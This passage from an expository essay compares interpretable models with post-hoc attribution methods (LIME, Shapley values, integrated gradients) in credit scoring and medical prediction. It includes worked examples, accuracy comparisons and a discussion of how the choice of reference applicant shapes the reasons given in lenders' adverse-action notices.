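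Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin about post-hoc explanations but thinks that language models have removed the choice in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." This is a fair point about a system that has to read doctors' notes, but it hardly applies to a bank that scores applicants on twenty numbers, because that task never required a language model.

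The philosopher Alex London's more basic objection is that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without a settled account of why it works. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. London argued in 2019 that a well-tested model should be accepted on the same basis, and that insisting on interpretability could leave patients with less accurate models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from a premise close to Rudin's. They consider current explanation methods too unreliable to justify a decision about an individual patient, and they prefer thorough testing on varied groups of patients to more explanations.

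This argument is stronger for hospitals than for American lenders, because a bank that refuses credit must give the applicant specific and accurate reasons, however well it has tested the model. Even in medicine, testing is enough only if it resembles the way staff will use the model, and the pneumonia case below shows how the two can differ.

### How the interpretable models work

**Scorecards.** Lenders have used these for decades. The developer sorts each input into bins and gives each bin a number based on past customers. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, set out the standard formula, called weight of evidence:

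WoE = ln(share of all good payers in the bin ÷ share of all defaulters in the bin)

Suppose customers with two or more missed payments make up 10% of a lender's good payers and 40% of its defaulters. Their bin gets the value ln(0.10/0.40), or about −1.39. A logistic regression then gives each input a weight, adds the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender can check which inputs lost the applicant the most points.

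Scorecards can be much shorter than this. Software that Rudin developed with Berk Ustun searches for the best scorecard whose points are whole numbers between −10 and 10, penalizing each extra input. One scorecard it produced predicts rearrest from five yes-or-no facts. Being 18 to 24 at release and having at least two prior arrests each add a point, and a total of 2 points means a 73.1% risk.

**Additive models with pairwise terms.** These replace the bins with curves. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write the model as

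g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The left side is the predicted risk on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)). On the right, β0 is a baseline, each fj is a curve for one input, and each fij is a heat map for a pair of inputs that act together. To score a patient, the software reads one number off each curve and heat map, adds them to the baseline, and converts the sum into a probability. The fitting procedure fits the single-input curves first, then searches the remaining errors for useful pairs. For the pneumonia model, it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs.

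The age curve in the pneumonia model is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50. It crosses zero at around 70, reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and then levels off. With a baseline risk of 10% and every other term at zero, a 45-year-old would have a 7.8% risk of dying and an 86-year-old 13.6%. The curve falls after age 100, almost certainly because so few patients were that old. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, removes this drop by constraining the curve never to fall.

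**Constrained networks.** Developers can put the same kind of constraint on a neural network, so that the risk never falls as a given input rises. The small credit network in the first section already meets this constraint for missed payments. Missed payments enter h1 with a weight of +1, and h1 enters the risk with a weight of +0.6, so an extra missed payment can never lower the risk. In a larger network, developers can guarantee this by allowing no negative weights on any path from the input to the output, provided that each hidden unit's output never falls as its total rises.

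The guarantee holds for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the test data. It rules out absurd refusals, such as turning someone down for having missed too few payments. But it gives only the direction of an input's effect, so a constrained network with many layers still needs a separate method to measure how much each input counted.

**Concept bottleneck models** have two parts. In the standard form given in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), an encoder turns the input x into predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and a second part turns those concepts into the decision, ŷ = f(ĉ). For a chest scan, the concepts might be "fluid around the lung" and "enlarged heart". If the model wrongly predicts fluid, a radiologist can switch that concept off and get a new prediction. The developer has to choose the concepts and usually needs training cases that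 experts have labelled with them. The encoder is still an ordinary deep model, so the design explains how the decision follows from the predicted concepts but not why the encoder predicted them.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

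The project also tried a method that produced readable rules, and one rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Hospitals treated asthmatic patients with pneumonia as emergencies and usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

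The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps for pregnant women. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

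Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to one of the project's datasets of 14,199 patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspect the same cause for these two and suggest removing or redrawing their curves if further investigation confirms it.

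This case is the best answer to London's argument, at least where testing means checking predictions against held-back records. Those records contain the same asthmatic patients who did well in intensive care, so a model would have scored better for learning the dangerous pattern. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have exposed the pattern, but only by putting patients at risk. A post-hoc method might also have revealed it in a neural network if someone had thought to look at asthma, so the case does not show that an interpretable model was necessary. In his 2022 slides, however, Caruana calls the original version of the model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the care they actually get.

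### Where interpretable models fail

A model can be interpretable in principle but too big to read. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could read in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, and it has 4,456 terms. They showed the six largest terms for each of three patients rather than trying to examine the whole model. That explains individual predictions fairly well, but it loses the main advantage of the pneumonia model, which was that someone could look through every term and spot a curve that made no medical sense.

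Correlated inputs are harder to deal with because the curves still look clear. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes an additive model with a flat curve for race, which appears to show that race makes no difference. But the curve for postcode may have absorbed the effect of race, which makes the effect easy to miss. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that models of similar accuracy can also have quite different curves. A large Rashomon set therefore makes it risky to treat any one model's curves as facts about the world, even though it also makes a simple model likely to exist.

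A correct weight curve can still mislead if one part of it is read alone. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) fits a model to the daily account balances of Danish bank customers. The model's weight on available funds is positive about three months before the scoring date and strongly negative at the date itself. Together, these weights detect a decline, so a customer whose funds have fallen to a certain level scores as riskier than one whose funds have risen to it. Read alone, the early weight would wrongly suggest that having more money made customers riskier. A lender that forced every weight to be negative because that seemed sensible would have removed the model's ability to detect the decline.

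Concept bottleneck models have a problem called leakage, in which the value for a concept carries information about something else. The encoder usually passes on each concept as a decimal instead of a yes or no. If the developer trains the encoder and the final predictor together, these decimals can carry any information that improves the final prediction. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network classifies people as male partly from the name of a basketball team, which is encoded in the value for "young". This leakage can't be detected from the accuracy figures. A doctor who corrected a leaky concept would also unknowingly delete the extra information.

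*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept as

CTL = max(0, I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c*, y)/H(y))

The predicted concept is c, its true value is c*, and the outcome is y. I measures how much information a concept contains about the outcome, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. A positive score means that the predicted concept contains more information about the outcome than the true one does, so it must include information that the true one lacks.

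*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores of this kind for four designs. The ordinary version scored 0.052, and two versions with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002, but it predicts the outcome from the image and not from the concepts, so its concepts do not explain the decision. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no before the second part uses it. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that a decision based only on the concepts can be much less accurate when they leave out something that matters.

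### How large the accuracy gaps are

Recent credit studies disagree about the gap. All the figures below are AUCs.

| Study and data | Cases | Interpretable models | Less readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunholm and colleagues, Danish borrowers | 129,789 (25,285 in the test) | Daily-balance model 0.900; logistic regression 0.890 | Boosted trees 0.894 |
| The same models on later borrowers | 177,338 | Daily-balance model 0.890; logistic regression 0.882 | Boosted trees 0.885 |
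| Kanziga and colleagues, Taiwanese card accounts | 30,000 | Logistic regression 0.719 | Boosted trees 0.775 |
| Alcarva, southern European digital lender | 20,000 | Logistic regression 0.734 | Neural network 0.792 |
| Caruana and colleagues, pneumonia deaths | 14,199 | Additive model with pairs 0.858; logistic regression 0.843 | Boosting 0.849 |
| Caruana and colleagues, hospital readmission | 296,724 | Additive model with pairs 0.783; logistic regression 0.752 | Boosting 0.784 |

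In the Danish study, the difference in performance between the interpretable model and the boosted trees was small and not statistically significant. Most of the interpretable model's lead over logistic regression came from daily data. Its AUC dropped to 0.892 when Brunholm and colleagues refitted it on month-end balances alone. The comparison with the boosted trees somewhat favours the interpretable model, because the trees used only month-end figures and might have outperformed it with daily ones. The results still suggest that an interpretable model can capture some of what deep models gain from raw transactions. One author works for the bank that supplied the data.

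Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a much larger gap of 0.058. The neural network also treated a disadvantaged group worse than logistic regression did. The disparate-impact ratio, which is that group's rate of favourable decisions divided by everyone else's, was 0.58 for the network and 0.67 for logistic regression. Correcting for this during training raised the network's ratio to 0.84 and left it with an AUC of 0.765, so the corrected network was fairer and more accurate than the uncorrected logistic regression.

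Logistic regression is the weakest interpretable model in most of these rows, so beating it does not prove that a lender needs a black box. On the readmission data, it scored 0.031 below boosting, while the additive model matched boosting. However, the clinical figures are old, and none come from a modern deep network. Additive models also lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), which adds that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. Corporate default may depend on inputs in this way. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026), logistic regression scored 0.551 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, and boosted trees did best, ahead of a neural network.

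Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise in which boosted trees correct the errors of a scorecard. On the Taiwanese data, the combined model was as accurate as boosted trees alone, with an AUC of 0.776, but only 6.3% of the test cases got a score that came almost entirely from the scorecard. They also built a version to predict who has a bank account in four East African countries. In that version, the opaque boosted trees were 18 percentage points more likely to have a large share in a rural person's score than in an urban person's. If a lender used such a model, the customers with the least schooling and the thinnest records could get the worst explanations.

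There is less evidence on credit scoring than the number of papers suggests. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, cite a finding that credit-scoring papers from 2016 to 2020 used fewer than three datasets on average. Many public datasets also include information recorded after the outcome, such as amounts recovered from defaulters, which makes a model look better than it could be in use.

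### What a gap means in 10,000 decisions

An AUC gap can be converted only roughly into a difference in decisions. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,520 would default, matching the default rate in Alcarva's data, and refuses the 2,000 with the highest scores. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and good payers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUC | Defaulters refused | Good payers refused | Defaulters accepted |
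|---|---|---|---|
| 0.734 | 682 | 1,318 | 838 |
| 0.782 | 783 | 1,217 | 737 |
| 0.792 | 805 | 1,195 | 715 |

The full gap between Alcarva's two models means that the more accurate one refuses about 123 more defaulters and accepts about 123 more good payers. That difference matters, especially to the good payers. A gap of 0.01 changes the decision for about 22 people in each group. A small lender might willingly accept that loss in exchange for a model it can read, but at the same rate a bank with 100 million customers would accept 220,000 more defaulters and refuse 220,000 more good payers.

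Suppose hospital staff can telephone 1,000 of every 10,000 patients they discharge, and 891 of the 10,000 will be readmitted within a month. The additive readmission model would put about 327 of those 891 on the call list, and logistic regression about 289. Replacing the additive model with boosting would barely change the number of readmitted patients on the list.

These net figures don't show how many individual decisions change. Two models with the same AUC can refuse different people, so a lender that switches to an equally accurate interpretable model may still reverse the outcome for hundreds of applicants.

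### Making the comparison

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, a 2020 guide to common mistakes, recommends starting with a simple model, then trying an additive one, and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance. Developers should try several interpretable methods along the way, because they can't tell in advance which will do best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. If a performance gap remains, the Danish study suggests looking for better inputs before switching to a deep model. The final comparison should use cases from a later period than the training data, because the model will be used on cases that arise after it is trained.

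One of Rudin's proposals would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model. Nobody could meet that burden if it were taken literally, because failing to find a good interpretable model does not prove that none exists. Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were, is much more practical. A bank examiner or hospital committee could ask for those figures without a new law.

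## Measuring how much each input counted and stating the reasons

A lender that keeps a deep model still has to work out which inputs led to each refusal. Unlike a scorecard, a network has no separate points for utilisation or income, so the lender needs an attribution method to produce something like them. Three of the best known are LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. The small credit network is simple enough that all three can be calculated by hand.

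The network gave the refused applicant a risk of 0.72, based on utilisation of 0.9, missed payments of 0.8 and income of 0.4. A score is high or low only relative to another score, so an attribution needs a reference applicant for comparison. The first reference is applicant A, who has utilisation of 0.3, no missed payments and income of 0.6. The network gives A a risk of 0.10, so the attribution must divide a difference of 0.62 among the three inputs.

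If the model were a weighted sum, each input's share would be its weight times the difference between the two applicants. In the network, the effect of one input depends on the others. Raising applicant A's utilisation from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.12 to the risk, but the same change adds 0.56 for someone who already has the refused applicant's missed payments and income. Both figures are correct, so an attribution method needs a rule for combining them.

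This table gives the network's output for every mixture of the two applicants.

| Inputs set to the refused applicant's values (the rest are A's) | h1 | h2 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| utilisation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| missed payments | 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| income | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| utilisation, missed payments | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| utilisation, income | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| missed payments, income | 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 |
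| all three | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the complicated model with a simple one that only has to work near the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure. The software makes many altered copies of the case by switching some of its inputs off, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum, g, to the model's outputs, f, by choosing the coefficients that minimise

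Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, D is its distance from the original case, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. LIME also limits how many inputs g may use, so that a person can read the result.

For text, switching an input off means deleting a word. Numerical inputs have no obvious equivalent, so here "off" means taking A's value. Three inputs give only eight possible copies, all shown in the table, so no sampling is needed. If each replaced input divides a copy's weight by three (σ² of about 0.91, with D² counting the replaced inputs), the fitted coefficients are 0.45 for utilisation, 0.33 for missed payments and 0.06 for income.

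These coefficients add up to 0.84, not 0.62. The fitted model puts the refused applicant's risk at 0.69, close to the true 0.72, but it puts A's at −0.15, which is impossible for a risk. As its designers intended, the model is a fair approximation near the applicant but a poor one further away. The coefficients also depend on σ. If all eight copies count equally, they fall to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.04, and the method does not determine which σ is right.

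Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a deeper limit. If the model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well, although the software can measure and report how good the fit is. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) rules out local linear fits for credit refusals when the refused and accepted applicants are far apart, for the reason the −0.15 illustrates.

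LIME has a better record at finding mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. The explanation for one post picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A developer can tell from this that the classifier would fail on other posts, even without exact coefficients.

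### Shapley values: averaging over every order

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among players whose contributions depend on who else has already joined. Players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount the total rises when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders. In a credit model, the players are the inputs, and an input joins when its value is switched from the reference applicant's to the refused applicant's.

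Three inputs can join in six orders. Utilisation adds 0.12 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.48 when it follows missed payments alone, 0.20 when it follows income alone, and 0.56 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 0.34. The general formula groups together the orders that give the same result:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input k. The number of inputs is d, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two:

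utilisation = ⅓(0.12) + ⅙(0.48) + ⅙(0.20) + ⅓(0.56) = 0.34

The same calculation gives missed payments 0.24 and income 0.04. The total is 0.62, exactly the gap.

Using this idea to explain models is older than its best-known form, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. They proved that only Shapley values have all of these properties:

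- The attributions add up to the gap.
- An input that is "missing" gets zero. With a single reference applicant, this covers any input on which the two applicants have the same value.
- If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's weighted fit produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights and matches the model exactly at both ends, here A and the refused applicant. This version is called Kernel SHAP. With three inputs, it gives equal weight to the six mixtures in between. LIME's coefficients did not add up to the gap because its usual weights come from a rule of thumb.

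SHAP is less definitive than the proof makes it sound. The proof shows that there is one fair way to divide v among the inputs, but someone must first choose v by deciding what value an input takes when it is left out.

### Integrated gradients: adding up the slope along a path

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one per input, that show how fast the score rises as each input increases slightly. For the refused applicant, the slopes are 1 for utilisation, 0.6 for missed payments and −0.4 for income, as in the reduced formula from the first section. Multiplying each slope by the applicant's difference from A gives 0.60, 0.48 and 0.08. The total, 1.16, is almost twice the gap because the calculation assumes that both hidden units were on all the way from A to the applicant.

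Multiplying the slope by the change can also greatly understate an input's contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the score 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then flattens out. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so the method would attribute only 0.034 to x, even though x is the only input and accounts for the whole increase.

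Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan solved this problem in 2017 by averaging the slope over the whole journey. Integrated gradients moves every input in a straight line from the reference x′ to the applicant x:

IGₖ = (xₖ − x′ₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xₖ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the journey from A, unit h2 switches on at α = 0.375 and h1 at α = 0.5, where α is the fraction of the journey completed. The slope for utilisation is therefore 0 at first, then 0.4, then 1, and its average is 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.55. Multiplying this average by the change of 0.6 gives 0.33.

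| Method, with reference applicant A | Utilisation | Missed payments | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weight cut to a third per replaced input) | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Slope at the applicant × change | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Shapley values | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the Shapley method switches inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, while integrated gradients moves all the inputs together.

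Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, and the total can be used to check the result. Ten evenly spaced steps on the example give a total of 0.612, which is 0.008 too low. Each step computes the slopes for all the inputs at once, so integrated gradients is practical for networks with thousands of inputs. The method does not work for boosted trees, because their scores change in jumps and have a slope of zero nearly everywhere.

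### How the reference applicant changes the reasons

The methods agree that utilisation counted most against the refused applicant, but it no longer does when the reference applicant is changed. Applicant B has utilisation of 0.8, no missed payments and an income of 0.9, and the network gives B a risk of 0.10, the same as A's. Applicant C has utilisation of 0.8, missed payments of 0.5 and an income of 0.3, and only just qualifies, with a risk of 0.48.

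| Reference applicant | Risk | Utilisation | Missed payments | Income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light borrower | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| B: heavy borrower with a high income | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| C: barely accepted | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.24 |

Utilisation drops from the first reason for refusal to the last when the reference changes from A to B, though the network and the refused applicant stay the same. B borrows almost as heavily as the refused applicant, so borrowing cannot explain much of the difference between them. When the reference is C, income counts in the applicant's favour and should not be listed as a reason. Switching methods would not help, since integrated gradients gives 0.08, 0.37 and 0.17 with reference B.

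Each row correctly answers the question "Why did this applicant score worse than that one?" The choice of reference matters more when a model has forty inputs and a notice gives only four reasons, because it can determine which factors the applicant is told about. With three inputs, a notice could list them all.

Regulation B leaves the choice largely open. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a lender selecting reasons from a credit score may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the passing score. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. If A resembled this lender's average applicant, the lender could defend putting utilisation first, but it could equally defend putting missed payments first by comparing the same person with applicants like C.

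Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused someone, partly to show where the application fell short of qualifying, and an applicant who qualified easily is a poor guide to that. Their argument seems right, and it counts against a common practice. Nair and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo, report that lenders often choose a reference with values near the best possible. The reference in their example has a 1.6% chance of default, although the cutoff is 25%. A lender that uses such a reference would need to check that its reasons are similar to those that one of the commentary's methods would give.

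Even a rule to compare refused applicants with people near the cutoff leaves open which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. The two ways of choosing gave different leading reasons for 32% of applicants.

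Their most extreme case was an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. Compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 to a log-odds gap of 1.76, and card borrowing contributed −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so the contribution of late payments fell to 0.61, and card borrowing became the leading reason at 1.14. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed the leading reason for only about 7% of applicants, so the choice of reference mattered more in this simulation than the model's errors.

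Hospitals face the same choice when deciding whom to compare a patient with. Comparing someone in intensive care with a healthy adult will attribute a high risk score mostly to things that everyone on the ward has in common. Comparing them with the ward's typical patient would show what is unusual about them, which is probably what the doctor wants to know.

### Breaking or preserving correlations

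Replacing inputs one at a time can create records that match no real person. Suppose an applicant owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit, and the model takes the balance, the limit and the utilisation as separate inputs. Replacing only the balance with $1,000 leaves a record that lists 90% utilisation when the balance is 10% of the limit. The network will still score that record, but its training did not prepare it to do so sensibly.

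The alternative preserves the correlations between inputs. The software averages the score over people who share the applicant's values for the inputs already switched on, so the other inputs take values that normally accompany them rather than the reference applicant's values. This avoids impossible combinations of values, but it requires a good estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which is hard to get. It can also give credit to an input that the model never uses.

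For example, suppose the lender's file has an extra column that duplicates the missed-payments figure, and the network ignores it. If the method breaks correlations, the duplicate gets zero, because changing it never changes the score. If the method preserves them, switching on the duplicate also reveals the missed payments. With A's values for everything else, the Shapley values become 0.40 for utilisation, 0.09 for missed payments, 0.09 for the duplicate and 0.04 for income, so the unused duplicate ranks above income, which does affect the score.

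That result is unacceptable in a notice, because the commentary requires reasons to relate only to the factors actually scored. Breaking correlations is therefore the safer default for lenders, and Sarpong and Commey recommend it for most tables of data. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease might reasonably preserve the correlations instead.

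The name SHAP is used for both approaches. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in the form that preserves correlations between inputs, then simplified the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent, which breaks those correlations. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches give the same values only when the inputs are independent.

### Sampling error

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's score for every combination of inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations and forty have about a trillion, so software usually samples some of the orders in which inputs can be added and averages each input's effect across them. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for tree models, but deep networks in general have no equivalent.

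The error can be large enough to swap the order of two reasons. In the example with reference A, utilisation counts for 0.10 more than missed payments on average, but the difference in a single order ranges from −0.30 to 0.50. An estimate from 25 random orders would put missed payments first in roughly one run in eleven. With 100 orders, that would happen in fewer than one run in a hundred.

LIME has the same weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their weighting made it fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat its answer, but that answer could still be wrong. A better check is to increase the number of samples until the ranking stops changing.

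### From attributions to a notice

Before computing attributions, the lender should confirm that the model made the decision. Some lenders, for instance, automatically refuse anyone who has declared bankruptcy. The commentary requires the notice to name that factor, regardless of what an attribution of the score would show.

The lender should then group inputs that measure the same thing. Nair and colleagues show why with a network that has three hidden layers and ten inputs, trained on simulated credit-card data. They explained one applicant's 85.8% chance of default in log-odds, first with the inputs separate and then with related inputs combined.

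| Input | Separate | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days late, past 12 months | 1.85 | |
| Accounts 60 days late, past 6 months | 0.98 | |
| Total amount past due | 1.71 | |
| All late-payment inputs together | | 4.48 |
| Age of oldest credit account | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Balances (two inputs) | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Utilisation (two inputs) | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Credit inquiries (two inputs) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

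A list of the four largest separate values would have included late payments three times. Grouping leaves two distinct reasons, late payments and a short credit history.

The lender has to form the groups before the calculation and switch each group as a unit. It cannot run standard SHAP software and add up the results afterwards, because the three separate late-payment values total 4.55, not 4.48. Switching whole groups also prevents impossible combinations within a group, like the record with the nearly unused card. Grouping also keeps the compute needed for an exact calculation low, since the six groups that Sudjianto and Burakov used need only 64 model runs per reference applicant.

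Next, the lender should choose the reference applicants once, before it sees the cases, and record the choice. Choosing a new reference for each refusal would give it some control over which reason comes out. Averaging the attributions over many real applicants near the cutoff is closer to the commentary's first method than using one invented person. The record should also cover the other choices that affect the result. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for this includes the exact output explained, the grouping, the treatment of correlations, the number of samples and the known weaknesses of the method. Their worked example for a credit model fits in a paragraph and notes that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71.

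How to rank the groups depends on what a "principal reason" is. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines the term well. Ranking by Shapley value means treating the groups with the largest shares of the gap as the principal reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which choosing reasons by Shapley value serves the applicant badly. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove the full 4. If the applicant's credit file had that figure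 wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone is not a reliable fix. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule. A lender could run both rankings and have someone review the cases where they differ, which would at least catch the misreported utilisation.

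Factors with negative values helped the applicant, so they have to come off the list however the factors are ranked. Very small positive ones probably should too. Measured against A, income accounts for 0.04 of 0.62, which would be hard to justify as a principal reason.

The last step is to put the result into words. A group's attribution does not identify which field to name. If "card borrowing" scores highly, the cause might be a high balance, a low limit or both, and someone has to compare the applicant's values with the reference group's to find out. A notice also does not have to say whether a value was too high or too low, so readers will assume the usual meaning. In the extreme case from Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and against the random group its age counted as the second-largest factor behind the refusal. The researchers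 had deliberately built a model in which an older file raises the risk for heavy borrowers. A notice reading "length of credit history" would be accurate, but nearly everyone would take it to mean that the history was too short.

For the applicant in the running example, a comparison with C leads to a letter with two reasons: missed payments and heavy use of available credit.

### Neither a cause nor advice

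An attribution describes how the model used an input. It is not evidence that the input causes default or any other outcome. For example, an attribution for one of the pneumonia models would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the model's estimate of a patient's risk, but it would have been dangerous to conclude that asthma itself lowers the risk.

Attributions are also easy to misread as advice. Cutting utilisation to A's level would lower the applicant's risk by 0.56, from 0.72 to 0.16. An applicant who took utilisation's share against A, 0.34, as the expected reduction would wrongly predict a risk of 0.38. The two figures differ because the Shapley value is an average that includes cases where other inputs still have A's values, whereas the applicant would change utilisation while keeping their own values for the other inputs.

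The ranking can mislead even more than the sizes. Reducing utilisation below 0.68 would get this applicant the loan, but no rise in income alone would. Yet against B, income scores 0.18 and utilisation only 0.05, which suggests that earning more is the better plan. Because the scores don't show which changes would reverse the decision, someone who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual.

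One applicant's attribution reveals little about how the model treats anyone else. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might decide other cases. They proved that SHAP values for decision trees of unlimited depth rule out nothing beyond what the score itself does, even when the values are calculated exactly. The slopes of a smooth function are equally uninformative if nothing limits how sharply it can bend. Seeing explanations for any finite number of cases does not solve the problem.

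The same explanations become informative once the reader knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its trees are shallow or that its slopes and curvature are small. A lender can therefore make an attribution more useful by also supplying facts about the whole model. An auditor who reads that missed payments contributed 0.24 to one refusal cannot tell how they would affect the next applicant. But if the lender can also prove that an extra missed payment never lowers anyone's predicted risk, the auditor at least knows that one would not help that applicant.

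## Explaining decisions made from medical images

The attributions in the credit example were readable because each input, such as missed payments, was familiar to a loan officer and meant the same thing for every applicant. A chest X-ray shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels gives a network 102,400 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel. The same pixel may show a rib in one patient and the heart in the next, depending on how they stood. Changing that pixel alone would barely change the score, because a shadow on the lung is a pattern of brightness across hundreds of neighbouring pixels.

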